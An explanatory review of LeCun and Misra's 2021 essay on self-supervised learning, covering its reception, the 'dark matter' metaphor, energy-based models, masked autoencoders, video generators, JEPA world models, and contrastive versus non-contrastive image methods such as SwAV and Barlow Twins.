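# LeCun and Misra's 2021 essay "Self-supervised learning: The dark matter of intelligence"

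## What the essay argues and how it was received

*Self-supervised learning: The dark matter of intelligence* is an essay on how machines might acquire common sense. Yann LeCun and Ishan Misra published it on 4 March 2021 on the research blog of Facebook, now Meta. LeCun, a Turing Award winner, was the company's chief AI scientist, and Misra was a research scientist at Facebook AI Research. They argue that a machine could build general knowledge of the world by predicting hidden parts of unlabelled data, and that it would then need far less teaching for each new task.

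The essay came out on the same day as a companion post, *SEER* (2021), in which Facebook announced an image model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and released VISSL, the software library its engineers had used to build it. LeCun and Misra use SEER as their main evidence about images, and near the end they describe Facebook's hate-speech filters, so the essay is partly a research programme and partly company news.

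### The basic terms

In supervised learning, a model trains on examples that people have labelled with the right answer, such as a photo labelled "cow." In self-supervised learning, the model predicts a hidden part or property of its input from the rest, so nobody has to label anything. LeCun and Misra illustrate this with the sentence "The (blank) chases the (blank) in the savanna." For each blank, the model scores every word in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the score of the original word. LeCun and Misra argue that to predict the missing words well, the model must learn that lions and cheetahs chase antelope and wildebeest on the savanna, while cats chase mice in the kitchen.

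Self-supervised training usually comes first, in a general phase called pretraining. A pretrained network turns any input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Researchers can then fine-tune the network, which means training it further on a particular task, usually with labels. The essay's example is sorting texts by topic. Or they can use frozen features, which means leaving the network unchanged and training only a simple classifier on its outputs. Because fine-tuning lets the labels reshape the network itself, a high score after fine-tuning is weaker evidence of what the network learned without labels than a high score with frozen features. Image models are usually scored by top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the model's first guess is right, on ImageNet, a large collection of photos that people sorted into categories.

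LeCun and Misra prefer "self-supervised" to the older term "unsupervised", which they consider misleading because the method uses far more feedback than supervised learning does. In the slides for a January 2017 talk, *A Path to AI*, LeCun roughly estimated that a human label gives a model between 10 and 10,000 bits of information per example, while predicting future video frames gives it millions. Reinforcement learning, where the model gets only an occasional reward, gives it a few bits. He warned on the same slide that the millions of bits are unreliable, a caveat missing from the essay.

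### The argument

The essay begins by arguing that supervised learning produces good specialist models but that nobody can label everything in the world. Some tasks, such as translating languages with few written resources, also lack enough labelled data. In a 2021 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Misra said that the full ImageNet dataset covers about 22,000 concepts and 14 million images, and that annotating it took about 22 human years.

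People seem to need much less instruction than supervised systems. LeCun and Misra write that small children who are shown a few drawings of cows will eventually recognise any cow, whereas a supervised system needs many pictures and may still miss a cow lying on a beach. A person learns to drive in about 20 hours. LeCun and Misra's explanation is that people already know how the world works and have to learn only what is new. They identify this background knowledge with common sense, and they offer as a "working hypothesis" that it forms the bulk of intelligence in humans and animals.

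LeCun and Misra suggest that a machine could acquire common sense partly as babies do. Babies, they say, learn largely by observation, and in this way pick up gravity and object permanence (the fact that things still exist when out of sight). Self-supervised learning also works from observation, without a teacher. Much of the argument rests on this analogy, but the essay cites no study of infants to support it. LeCun and Misra also write that people later act on the world and learn from the results by trial and error, which involves much more than filling in blanks, as self-supervised models do.

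Self-supervised learning already worked for text. Language models such as Google's BERT, pretrained to predict hidden words, performed considerably better than models trained on labels alone. Images had lagged behind, and LeCun and Misra attribute this mainly to uncertainty. A model can score every word in a vocabulary, but nobody can list every frame that might come next in a video. They describe newer methods within a common framework of "energy-based models" and present SEER, which reached 84.2 percent top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, as a sign that the gap is closing.

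That figure measures how well a model identifies what is in a photograph. The essay includes no measurement of common sense, so even if LeCun and Misra's claims about SEER are all correct, the inference from good image features to knowledge of how the world works still depends on the comparison with babies.

LeCun and Misra hedge most on the claims with the least evidence, which are about common sense and human-level intelligence. They call self-supervised learning "one of the most promising ways" to "approximate a form of common sense", and describe it as one step towards human-level intelligence, with surely many more to come. They are more definite about vision, promising in a parenthesis that the same gains will come for images as for text, and concluding that SEER's results show the shift to self-supervised learning can reach computer vision. A reader could accept these claims about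 vision and still doubt that prediction leads to common sense.

Little of the core argument was new in 2021. In the abstract of a 2016 talk, *Predictive Learning*, LeCun had already written that humans and animals acquire common sense by observing the world and acting in it, and that machines would need to learn predictive models of it. His 2017 slides contain most of the argument, including a definition of common sense as the ability to fill in the blanks. *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, a forum post, quotes an earlier statement of his on why images are harder than text. His preferred methods had changed, however. In 2017 LeCun thought generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fakes and a second learns to spot them, were "extremely promising". By 2021 he and Misra grouped them with methods they judged very inefficient to train.

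### What the "dark matter" is

LeCun and Misra write that "in a way, common sense is the dark matter of artificial intelligence," and they present self-supervised learning as a possible way to give AI systems common sense. The title seems to apply the phrase "dark matter" to self-supervised learning instead.

Later writers followed the title in calling self-supervised learning the dark matter of intelligence. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023), a long practical guide that LeCun co-wrote, does so in its opening sentence, with a footnote to the essay. A Meta AI post from April 2023 also uses the phrase this way. LeCun had himself applied the phrase to a learning method before the essay, so this usage is not simply a misreading. One of his 2017 slides reads "Unsupervised Learning is the Dark Matter (or Dark Energy) of AI", next to his well-known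 cake, in which unsupervised learning is the sponge, supervised learning the icing and reinforcement learning the cherry. When Lex Fridman asked him about the title in 2022, LeCun gave the phrase a third meaning. He said the dark matter was a kind of learning that humans and animals do and that machines do not yet reproduce properly, and that self-supervised learning was one attempt to reproduce it.

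Judging the essay depends on whether "dark matter" refers to self-supervised learning or to common sense. The method's spread through AI is enough to prove the title right on the first reading, but on the second, the method could succeed everywhere and AI could still lack common sense. LeCun's later position fits only the second reading. In slides from March 2024, he declared that self-supervised learning "has taken over the world" but listed world models and common sense among the things AI was still missing.

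The comparison of common sense to dark matter was in circulation before the essay. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit in Seattle, used almost the same sentence in MIT Technology Review's *The US military wants to teach AI some basic common sense* (2018), an article about a new programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He explained that common sense is a bit ineffable, "but you see its effects on everything". Physicists know about dark matter in roughly the same way. By April 2020, the label was familiar enough for Quanta Magazine (2020) to use it without attribution in a feature on the subject.

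That same month Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Dark, Beyond Deep*, worked the metaphor out in most detail. They use "dark matter" to mean what a viewer needs to understand a picture but cannot see in its pixels, and they sort it into functionality, physics, intent, causality and utility. A person looking at a kitchen scene infers that there is water in the kettle, and that somebody stood the ketchup bottle upside down so that gravity would move the ketchup towards the opening. They treat darkness as a matter of degree. A face is easy to recognise from its appearance, a chair is harder because chairs vary so much, and the liquid in the kettle is not visible at all. LeCun and Misra want much the same kind of knowledge but hope to get it from vastly more unlabelled data, while Zhu and colleagues call for "small data for big tasks" and for systems that reason explicitly about causes and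 intentions. Both proposals aim at learning a new task from few labelled examples, but Zhu and colleagues do not expect scaling up data-driven methods to achieve this.

Others have since applied the term "dark matter" to whatever they think the field neglects. Bolotta and Dumas (2021), in *Social Neuro AI*, apply it to social interaction and complain that AI research has mostly held a "solipsistic" view of intelligence. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, use it for brain functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from behaviour alone, such as monitoring one's own mistakes. They trace the metaphor from Ackerman, who applied it in 2000 to the specialised knowledge of adults, through Zhu and colleagues to Bolotta and Dumas. Their history omits LeCun and Misra, even though the gap they describe includes common-sense reasoning and remains after years of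 self-supervised training on human text and images.

### The press

Journalists covered SEER and said little about the essay. Jeremy Kahn's article in Fortune, *Facebook says its new Instagram-trained A.I. represents a big leap forward* (2021), came closest to the essay's larger argument, with an interview in which LeCun repeated the points about babies and teenage drivers. Kahn also raised energy use and bias, which the essay leaves out. LeCun dismissed worries about the energy use of large models but took bias more seriously. He suggested that a smaller, curated data set might be needed to untrain a particular prejudice. He also thought self-supervised systems were less prone to bias than some other systems, whose labels often come from biased people.

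Kahn made one error in SEER's favor, writing that it reached 84.2 percent on ImageNet "even though it had not been trained on that data". According to LeCun and Misra, the score followed supervised fine-tuning on ImageNet, so the model had seen the labels. The error is understandable because Facebook's companion post gives the figure right after describing the Instagram pretraining and does not mention fine-tuning. But Kahn should have had doubts, since his next paragraph reports that SEER scored 77.9 percent with a tenth of the ImageNet labels, which would be odd if it had scored 84.2 percent with none.

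VentureBeat, reporting on the same day, asked whether the Instagram users whose pictures were used to train SEER had been notified or given a chance to opt out. Priya Goyal, a Facebook software engineer, replied that Facebook informs account holders in its data policy that it uses their pictures for research. In the reported answer, she did not mention an opt-out. Facebook also said it would share neither the pictures nor the model, partly because the model might contain unintended biases. The question also applies to the essay, because "unlabelled" data can include personal photos, and asking each owner is impractical for a method that benefits from billions of them.

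### Researchers' responses

*Projection* (2021), a paper on human-like reasoning published the same month as the essay, cites it. Most of the direct discussion took place in videos and podcasts and was friendly.

Yannic Kilcher, who explains machine-learning papers on YouTube, covered the essay in a video that runs almost an hour and has about 94,000 views. He mostly explains what the essay says. In a list of corrections in the video's description, he withdraws his explanation of why BERT counts as a "contrastive" method (one that trains a model partly on examples that do not fit together) and admits that he has not worked out what was wrong with it. That a specialist was still unsure after an hour on the text suggests that the essay should have explained this part of its classification more fully. Kilcher was also on the panel when Misra appeared on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk,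 which devoted a segment to the essay.

In his interview with Misra, Fridman questioned the metaphor because physicists do not know what dark matter is, so perhaps the comparison fails, or perhaps it fits perfectly. He then listed questions the essay leaves open, including how to choose the data, how much a system must interact with the world and how much reasoning is involved. Misra described current self-supervised learning as a first step. Going a little beyond the essay, he said a machine might learn which of two objects is heavier by lifting them itself, or by watching which one takes a person longer to lift. He also argued that labels would be a poor foundation even if they were free, because people label inconsistently (when is a table a dining table?) and no list of categories is ever complete. A cross between a croissant and a doughnut, for example, needs a new category.

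In his own interview with Fridman in January 2022, LeCun was more cautious than the essay's title. He called filling in blanks "our best shot at the moment" but said it was unclear whether it would lead to human-level intelligence, or even a cat's. He added that nobody had really succeeded in getting a machine to learn about the visual world by watching video. He also named some of the "many steps" that the essay leaves unspecified. After learning to represent the world, machines would have to learn to reason and to plan at several levels of detail, and he said he had no idea how to do the planning.

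When Fridman raised the common objection that filling in blanks is just statistics, LeCun replied that intelligence may well be statistics of a particular kind. He argued that a model can learn what causes what if it takes its own actions as an input or watches other people act. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that such systems can never learn causes, but it is also a partial concession, because a model that fills in missing words has no actions of its own to learn from.

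Little published criticism addresses the essay itself, and most related criticism targets self-supervised learning or LeCun's wider views. One commenter on the forum of Numenta, a company that studies the brain for ideas about AI, objected that LeCun promotes a single type of learning when animals use all types. The forum post *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence* treats self-supervised learning as a deeper problem for AI than the limits of any particular language model.

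The psychologist Gary Marcus raised the objection closest to the essay's central step three years before the essay appeared. In *Deep Learning* (2018), he noted that LeCun wanted to replace labelled data sets with things like films, and distinguished this from "the kind of unsupervised learning that human children do", which he found more interesting and less discussed. LeCun and Misra treat the two as the same without arguing for it. If they are different, a machine could watch any amount of video without learning as a child does.

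## Why images are harder to predict than words, and the energy-based framing

LeCun and Misra argue that self-supervised learning lagged on images mainly because uncertainty is harder to represent for images than for text. If the missing word in a sentence about a chase in the savanna could be either "lion" or "cheetah", a language model can give both words high scores, but there is no equally simple way to represent uncertainty about a missing piece of a picture.

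### From word scores to energies

LeCun and Misra put this in terms of energy. An energy-based model takes two inputs, x and y, and outputs one number, E(x, y), which is low when the inputs are compatible and high when they are not. Here x is the sentence with its blank and y is a candidate word. Language models turn scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax, which in terms of energy is:

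p(y|x) = exp(−E(x, y)) / Z

The exponential is always positive and shrinks as the energy rises. Z is the sum of the exponentials for all the candidates, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the only candidates are "lion", "cheetah" and "cat", with energies of 1, 1.2 and 5. The exponentials are about 0.368, 0.301 and 0.007, so Z is about 0.676 and the probabilities are about 0.54, 0.45 and 0.01.

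A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of words, which a computer can easily sum over. But a tiny colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values. That allows about 10⁷³⁹⁸ images, too many for any computer to sum over. Video frames are larger still, and LeCun and Misra treat the number of possible frames as infinite.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because nobody can list all possible texts either. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, there are about 10⁴⁴⁷⁷ texts of 1,000 words. Language models avoid this problem by scoring one word at a time, and a model can do the same with an image. It can predict the first of the 3,072 numbers, then the second given the first, and so on, with only 256 possible values each time. Multiplying these probabilities gives the exact probability of the whole picture. iGPT, a 2020 model, learned about images by predicting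 sequences of pixels in roughly this way. So the size of Z rules out only the simplest way of getting probabilities over images.

The energy framing avoids Z. A model can compare two candidates using only their energies, because Z cancels out of the ratio of their probabilities. "Lion" is about 1.2 times (exp(0.2)) as probable as "cheetah", regardless of what else is in the vocabulary.

Another way to avoid Z is to have the model output a single image and penalise its squared difference from the real one. But this rewards averaging. Suppose a ball will roll to −1 or +1 with equal chance. Predicting +1 gives a squared error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2. Predicting 0 gives a squared error of 1 every time, the lowest average any single prediction can achieve, yet the ball never ends up at 0. In video, the average of many possible frames is a blur. LeCun (2026) illustrates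 this in *World Models*, the slides for an April lecture at Brown University, with blurry predictions from work he co-wrote a decade earlier.

### Joint embeddings, collapse and latent variables

Training an energy-based model requires lowering the energy of compatible pairs and keeping the energy of incompatible pairs higher. The first is easy because the training data is full of compatible pairs. LeCun and Misra consider the second the difficult part.

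LeCun and Misra considered the joint embedding architecture the most successful design for images. It uses two identical or nearly identical networks, one to embed x and the other to embed y, and the energy is the distance between the two embeddings. For example, if x and y are photos of the same car taken from slightly different positions and at different times of day, training moves their embeddings closer together. Because the model doesn't have to produce an image, it avoids averaging pixels across possible images.

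But the networks can also get a perfect score by giving every image the same embedding. The distance is then zero for two photos of one car, and also for a car and a cow. This is an example of collapse, in which incompatible pairs get energy as low as compatible ones. Joint-embedding methods differ mainly in how they prevent it.

A joint embedding can judge a proposed continuation of a video but can't propose one. For that, LeCun and Misra turn to latent variables. A latent variable, z, is an extra input that nobody observes, and changing it changes the prediction. In the case of the ball, the model could simply predict the value of z. The energy of an outcome y is then the smallest error that any allowed z can achieve:

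F(y) = min over z of (y − z)²

If z can only be −1 or +1, both real outcomes get zero energy, while y = 0 gets an energy of 1 and y = 3 gets an energy of 4. This is what a good model should do. But if z can be any number, every y has a z that matches it exactly, so every outcome gets zero energy. The model has then collapsed, despite having no embeddings, and has learned nothing about the ball.

This is why LeCun and Misra wanted to limit the latent variable's capacity, roughly how much information it can carry. They gave the example of the variational autoencoder (VAE), which makes z "fuzzy" so that it cannot specify an output exactly. They thought latent-variable models might be the better approach in the long run, but they knew of no perfect recipe for limiting capacity, and VAEs had not yet produced good features for vision.

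### Masked autoencoders

LeCun and Misra wrote that the techniques behind BERT "can't be easily extended" to images. Eight months later, He, Chen and colleagues, also at Facebook AI Research, extended them with a fairly simple method in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021). They divided each picture into patches, 196 in the standard setup, and hid 75 percent at random. A large network, the encoder, processes only the visible patches. A much smaller decoder takes the encoder's output, plus placeholders for the hidden patches, and predicts the missing pixels. Training minimises the squared error on the hidden patches, which is the loss that favours averaging over the possible answers. After training, researchers discard the decoder and keep the encoder.

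After fine-tuning, the best model reached 87.8 percent top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, using only the roughly one million images in ImageNet's standard training set. SEER had reached 84.2 percent after pretraining on a billion Instagram pictures. Because the two networks have different designs, it is fairer to compare the first network with and without pretraining. At a lower image resolution, it scored 83.1 percent when trained on labels from scratch and 86.9 percent when pretrained first.

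The method looked weaker with frozen features. A somewhat smaller model scored 73.5 percent, compared with 84.9 percent after full fine-tuning. But fine-tuning only the last of the model's 24 blocks of layers raised the score to 81.0 percent, which suggests that the encoder had learned much of the relevant information in a form that a simple classifier couldn't use.

Kaiming He and colleagues also explain differently why images had lagged behind text, and uncertainty is not among their reasons. They point out that the convolutional networks then standard in vision could not easily handle masked inputs. They also argue that images are highly redundant, so a model can fill in a small gap by copying from its surroundings, without understanding the scene. That is why they hid 75 percent of each image, when BERT typically hides 15 percent of a text. Finally, they found that the decoder matters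 more for images, because pixels carry less meaning than words.

An experiment by He and colleagues comes close to testing LeCun and Misra's diagnosis. They compared predicting pixels with predicting tokens from a finite vocabulary, which an earlier method, BEiT, produces from an image using a separate network. A model that predicts tokens can spread its probability over several of them, as a language model does with words. If the inability to express uncertainty had been the main obstacle, tokens should have helped a lot. Tokens gave 85.3 percent accuracy after fine-tuning and 71.6 percent with frozen features. Pixels, after each patch was adjusted for brightness and contrast, gave 85.4 and 73.9 percent. The test is imperfect because the token model expresses its uncertainty separately for each patch, not over the whole image. Still, I think it is decent evidence that a model can learn useful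 features without representing uncertainty well.

"Can't be easily extended" was a fair description of the methods of March 2021, but it stopped being true before the end of the year. LeCun and Misra had also written that the gap with text would close. Their view of the main reason for the gap looks wrong, though the masked autoencoder doesn't settle whether a model can represent a distribution over images, because it outputs only one reconstruction for each input.

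### Video generators

LeCun and Misra's bolder claim was that "we may never have techniques to represent suitable probability distributions" over things like the set of all possible video frames. Misra later worked on systems that are evidence against this claim. He is last author on *Emu Video* and one of those credited with an equal technical contribution to it. His own biography describes him as the tech lead of Movie Gen, a later and larger Meta project.

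*Emu Video* (Girdhar, Singh and colleagues, 2023) generates an image from a text description, then generates the frames that follow from the image and the text. The second step is close to LeCun and Misra's example of an intractable problem, predicting how a video continues. Human raters preferred the quality of its videos to that of Google's Imagen Video 81 percent of the time. *Movie Gen* (Movie Gen team at Meta, 2024) describes a model with 30 billion parameters that makes clips of up to 16 seconds and was trained on roughly a hundred million videos and a billion images.

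Emu Video is a diffusion model. In training, researchers add random noise to real videos and the network learns to remove it. To generate a video, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time over many steps. Movie Gen uses a related method called flow matching. Each training example mixes noise with a compressed version of a real video, and the network learns to predict the direction from the noise to the video.

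Movie Gen's videos aren't blurry averages, even though its training also minimises a squared error. To see why with the ball, suppose the model starts from a random number drawn from a bell curve around 0 and has to move it to −1 or +1. At first the number contains no information about the outcome, so the best prediction points towards the average, 0. Partway along, training examples mix noise with the outcome, so a value above 0 is more likely to come from +1. When the mixture is half noise and half outcome, for example, the value 0.3 comes from +1 about 77 percent of the time. The predicted direction therefore leans towards +1, and leans further as the noise shrinks. Although each step uses an average, starting points above 0 end at +1 and those below 0 end at −1, so the final result is one of the real outcomes.

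The starting noise here works as a latent variable, and LeCun's 2026 slides classify diffusion models this way. It has plenty of capacity, since for almost any output there is some starting noise that could produce it. The videos stay realistic because the model draws the noise at random from a fixed distribution, and nearly all such draws produce sensible videos. If the model could instead use whichever noise best matched a given video, it would have the same problem as the ball model whose z can be any number.

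Whether this refutes LeCun and Misra's claim depends on what it means to represent a distribution. If it means being able to draw varied, plausible samples, then models achieved it less than three years after LeCun and Misra wrote "may never", at least for short clips. Computing how probable a given video is would be a different ability. Flow-based models allow this in principle, by tracking how the flow stretches and squeezes the space of videos, but it takes a lot of computation and the resulting probabilities may be wrong. Human preferences don't settle the matter either, because a generator that always sent the ball to the right could produce flawless clips and still be wrong about half the futures. Beautiful clips are also not direct evidence that a model has learned useful features, which is a separate ability.

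Generative video models have since expanded beyond making clips from text. They now also simulate games such as Minecraft and Counter-Strike, producing the next frames in response to a player's actions. Misra seems to have kept the essay's premise but changed the method. In the abstract of a lecture, *Foundation models for video generation, editing, and personalization*, he describes video generation models as exploiting the "powerful predictive signal in videos".

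### LeCun's reply

LeCun drew nearly the opposite conclusion. In his April 2026 slides, he tells fellow researchers to "abandon generative models" and states that generative prediction "does not work" for images and video. Taken literally, that is hard to reconcile with Emu Video and Movie Gen. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, an account of a July 2026 talk, gives a more careful version, in which video generators get around the world's unpredictability by inventing plausible details. That is a fair description of sampling. If generators can invent such details, the dispute is then whether a machine that has to understand and act in the world needs them.

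LeCun's best argument is that long-range predictions become possible because they leave out detail, much as scientists study molecules without calculating the motion of every particle. In September 2026 he gave a keynote at ECCV, a computer vision conference. Its central example, as reported by the Chinese technology site Leiphone, was a camera pointed at the corner of a room. The next frame depends on whether somebody outside the picture walks in and whether the light changes. The current frame does not contain that information, but a generator has to fill in all of it anyway. The April slides give the example of a person planning a trip from an office in New York to Paris, who thinks first about getting to the airport and only later about hailing a taxi. The traveller never needs to know what each passing car will look like.

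His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network embeds the visible part, x, another embeds the hidden part, y, and a predictor estimates the second embedding from the first. The energy is the prediction error. In an ordinary joint embedding, the embeddings of x and y should be the same, but in a JEPA they can differ as long as the predictor can compute one from the other, so x can be the present and y the future. The encoder can drop unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. JEPAs can also collapse, so they need some protection against it.

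Meta's *I-JEPA* (2023), which Misra helped develop, was the first model of this kind for images. It predicts the embeddings of hidden blocks of a picture. Meta reports that a simple classifier trained on its frozen features did better than one trained on features from methods that reconstruct pixels or tokens. Masked autoencoders were weakest on this test, so the result is evidence for predicting embeddings, though only for recognising what is in a picture.

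*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, March 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, applies the idea to planning. Its model has just 15 million parameters and learns without rewards, from recorded camera frames and the actions a simulated robot or other agent took. An encoder compresses each frame into an embedding of 192 numbers, and a predictor uses recent embeddings and actions to predict the next embedding. The training loss is the squared error of that prediction plus a term that prevents collapse by keeping the embeddings spread out.

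To plan, the model embeds the current view and a picture of the goal. It tries many sequences of actions in its predictor, keeps the ones that end nearest the goal's embedding, and searches again around those. After the agent carries out the first few actions, the model plans again from the new view. Planning took under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, a system built on a much larger pretrained image encoder.

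LeWorldModel beat both DINO-WM and another JEPA, PLDM, at pushing a block into position and at moving a two-jointed arm to a target. DINO-WM did slightly better at manipulating a cube in three dimensions, and both other models did better at the easiest task, moving between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suggest that the two-room world is too simple for their anti-collapse term, which forces the embeddings to vary in many dimensions. They also acknowledge that the model can plan only a short way ahead.

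These are good results for such a small model, but they don't show that JEPAs plan better than video generators, because DINO-WM and PLDM also predict embeddings and the remaining baselines learn to act without generating video. The experiments also show a drawback of leaving out detail. When Maes and colleagues trained a separate decoder to turn the predicted embeddings back into pictures, the overall scene was right, but finer details were partly lost, such as the angle of the robot's gripper, which a robot may well need.

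### When one prediction is not enough

A more basic objection is that a JEPA with a single deterministic prediction can also average futures. In the ball example, if the encoder drops the information about which side the ball ends up on, the predictor has nothing to average, but a planner then lacks the information needed to catch the ball. If the encoder keeps that information, say as −1 and +1, the best squared-error prediction is again 0. Dropping details works for uncertainty that doesn't matter, like the leaves, but it doesn't help a self-driving car that needs to consider both that a pedestrian might cross and that she might wait.

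Huang's *VJEPA* (January 2026) makes the objection precise. Minimising a JEPA's squared error is equivalent to fitting a bell curve of fixed width around the predicted embedding, so the model cannot represent two separate futures or indicate how uncertain its prediction is. In Huang's variant, the predictor instead outputs a probability distribution over embeddings, from which a planner can draw several possible futures.

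But the choice of distribution matters. The best single bell curve for the ball is centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Its width correctly reflects the uncertainty, but it peaks where the ball never goes. Huang therefore allows for more flexible distributions, such as a mixture of several bell curves, which could put one peak at each outcome. So far the evidence comes from a toy problem where the model had to ignore a noisy distraction, which JEPAs were already supposed to do well.

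LeCun's framework allows for multiple futures. According to Meta's description of I-JEPA, a JEPA's predictor may take a latent variable as an extra input, and LeCun's diagrams for planning at several levels include one. LeWorldModel's predictor takes only embeddings and actions. Adding a latent variable would let it make several predictions, but would bring back the problem of limiting that variable's capacity, for which LeCun and Misra had no perfect recipe in 2021. In his 2026 slides, LeCun still wrote that inferring a latent variable "requires regularization". His advice to abandon probabilistic models also rules out Huang's solution, even though a distribution over 192 numbers should be far easier to handle than one over every pixel of a video.

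## Contrastive and non-contrastive methods, from SwAV and Barlow Twins to SEER

Every joint embedding needs some protection against collapse, and LeCun and Misra sort the methods for images by how they provide it. Contrastive methods raise the energy of chosen incompatible pairs, while non-contrastive methods prevent collapse without such pairs. LeCun and Misra thought non-contrastive methods were more promising, and SEER uses one called SwAV.

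### The contrastive loss

Most contrastive methods for images use a loss called InfoNCE. The computer makes two distorted copies, or views, of every image in a batch, for example by cropping and recolouring. For each view, the model then has to pick out the other view of the same image from a line-up that also contains other images. In SimCLR, a contrastive method from Google, the loss for image i is:

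L = −log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / (exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) + Σ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)) ]

Here sᵢᵢ is the similarity between the embeddings of the two views, sᵢⱼ is the similarity to another image j, and the sum runs over all the other images. The temperature, τ, sets how heavily the most similar unrelated images count. Suppose the two views have a similarity of 0.8, two unrelated images have similarities of 0.3 and 0.1, and τ is 0.2. The fraction is then about 0.90 and the loss about 0.11. If the first unrelated image had a similarity of 0.7 instead of 0.3, the fraction would drop to 0.61 and the loss would rise to 0.49, so training would push that image's embedding away.

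This is the softmax again, except that Z is replaced by a sum over the images in the batch instead of all possible images. LeCun and Misra object, in effect, that the batch contains too few images. One image can differ from another in so many ways that finding incompatible images to cover them all is "a nearly impossible task".

Contrastive methods did need many incompatible examples. *Barlow Twins* (Zbontar, Jing and colleagues, 2021), which LeCun and Misra co-wrote, reports that SimCLR loses about 4 percentage points of accuracy when the batch shrinks from 4,096 images to 256. MoCo, another contrastive method, typically stores more than 60,000 embeddings so that it has enough images to compare. But these methods didn't need to cover every possible difference, which would be a much bigger problem. A network can learn to separate cars from cows without seeing every car next to every cow.

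### SwAV

SwAV, introduced by Caron, Misra and colleagues (2020) in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments*, avoids comparing images with each other directly. It takes several views of each image, including two large random crops and some small, low-resolution crops that show only part of the scene. The network turns each view into an embedding of length 1.

The model also learns roughly 3,000 prototypes, which are vectors that act as the centres of clusters of similar images. An algorithm matches the embeddings in a batch to the prototypes by similarity, while giving every prototype an equal share of the batch. With four images and two prototypes, for example, each prototype gets two images, even if all four are slightly closer to the first. This gives each view a code, which lists how strongly the view belongs to each prototype.

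Two views of the same photo should have the same code, so SwAV predicts each view's code from the other view's embedding. Each prediction is a softmax over the prototypes, and training adjusts both the network and the prototypes to improve these predictions.

The equal shares are meant to prevent collapse, since a network that embeds every image identically provides no basis for assigning different images to different prototypes. But an image can belong partly to several prototypes. If every image belongs equally to all of them, the shares are equal and the codes are trivial to predict, even when all the embeddings are the same. Caron and colleagues saw this happen when the codes were too soft, so they kept them fairly sharp.

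SwAV reached 75.3 percent on ImageNet with frozen features from a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. The same network trained on labels scored 76.5 percent, and the best earlier self-supervised result was 71.1 percent, from MoCo v2. But Zbontar and colleagues list SwAV at only 71.8 percent without the small crops it uses as extra views of each image, so most of its lead came from those crops. Caron and colleagues found that adding small crops also improves SimCLR.

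### Barlow Twins

Barlow Twins needs neither clusters nor stored embeddings, and its two networks are identical. Its loss is:

L = Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼ²

Cᵢⱼ is the correlation across the batch between component i of the first views' embeddings and component j of the second views'. The first sum, the invariance term, is zero when each component is perfectly correlated between the two views. The second, the redundancy term, is zero when different components are uncorrelated, so that each carries different information. Zbontar and colleagues set the weight λ to 0.005.

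Suppose the embeddings have two components and C = [[0.9, 0.5], [0.5, 0.8]]. The invariance term is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. The redundancy term is 0.005 × (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.0025, so the loss is 0.0525.

Even with a weight of 0.005, the redundancy term can be large because it adds up over every pair of components. Zbontar and colleagues used 8,192 components, which gives about 67 million pairs. If all the components were copies of each other, the term would be about 335,000. With only two components, it would be 0.01, which is too small to matter.

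Barlow Twins reached 73.2 percent accuracy on ImageNet with frozen features, between MoCo v2 and SwAV, and its accuracy hardly changed with batches as small as 256. After fine-tuning on 1 percent of the labels, it scored 55.0 percent, slightly above SwAV's 53.9 percent.

Zbontar and colleagues also tested the effect of removing each term, using shorter training runs in which the full loss gave 71.4 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 57.3 percent without the redundancy term and to 0.1 percent without the invariance term, the rate for random guessing among 1,000 categories. Removing the redundancy term fell well short of causing complete collapse, probably because the invariance term still pushes for a correlation of 1, which requires each component to vary from image to image.

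### Where the categories break down

The essay lists all five methods in the table below as non-contrastive. The accuracies come from Zbontar and colleagues and are for frozen ResNet-50 features on ImageNet.

| Method | What prevents collapse | How the essay describes it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | Pushing images away from stored embeddings of other images | Two slightly different networks | 71.1% |
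| SimSiam | An extra predictor on one side and a fixed target on the other | Targets for groups of similar images | 71.3% |
| Barlow Twins | Uncorrelated components | Less redundancy between components | 73.2% |
| BYOL | An extra predictor on one side and a slowly changing network on the other | Two slightly different networks | 74.3% |
| SwAV | Equal shares for the clusters | Targets for groups of similar images | 75.3% |

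MoCo v2 is a contrastive method, although LeCun and Misra list it as non-contrastive. MoCo is short for "momentum contrast", and Zbontar and colleagues, including LeCun and Misra, describe its stored embeddings as negative samples, the usual name for incompatible examples. LeCun and Misra may have grouped it with BYOL because both methods have a second network whose parameters are a moving average of the first network's. That network helps prevent collapse in BYOL, while in MoCo it keeps the stored embeddings consistent with each other during training.

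SimSiam belongs with BYOL because its target is the embedding of another view of the same image, and training treats that embedding as fixed. It doesn't group images.

LeCun and Misra also call all non-contrastive methods "regularization methods", but the term doesn't fit BYOL or SimSiam. The losses in BYOL and SimSiam only reward similarity between two views and don't penalise collapse. Something about the training procedure prevents it. Later analyses found that the procedure has an effect similar to regularising the embeddings, but only under strong simplifying assumptions, such as a linear network.

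SwAV is harder to classify as contrastive or non-contrastive. Its paper's title includes the word "contrasting", and the researchers who built SEER discuss it under contrastive learning. By the essay's own definition it is non-contrastive, because it never treats one image as an incompatible example for another. But its softmax does contrast the right prototypes with the wrong ones, so the success of SEER, which uses SwAV, is poor evidence that contrast is unnecessary.

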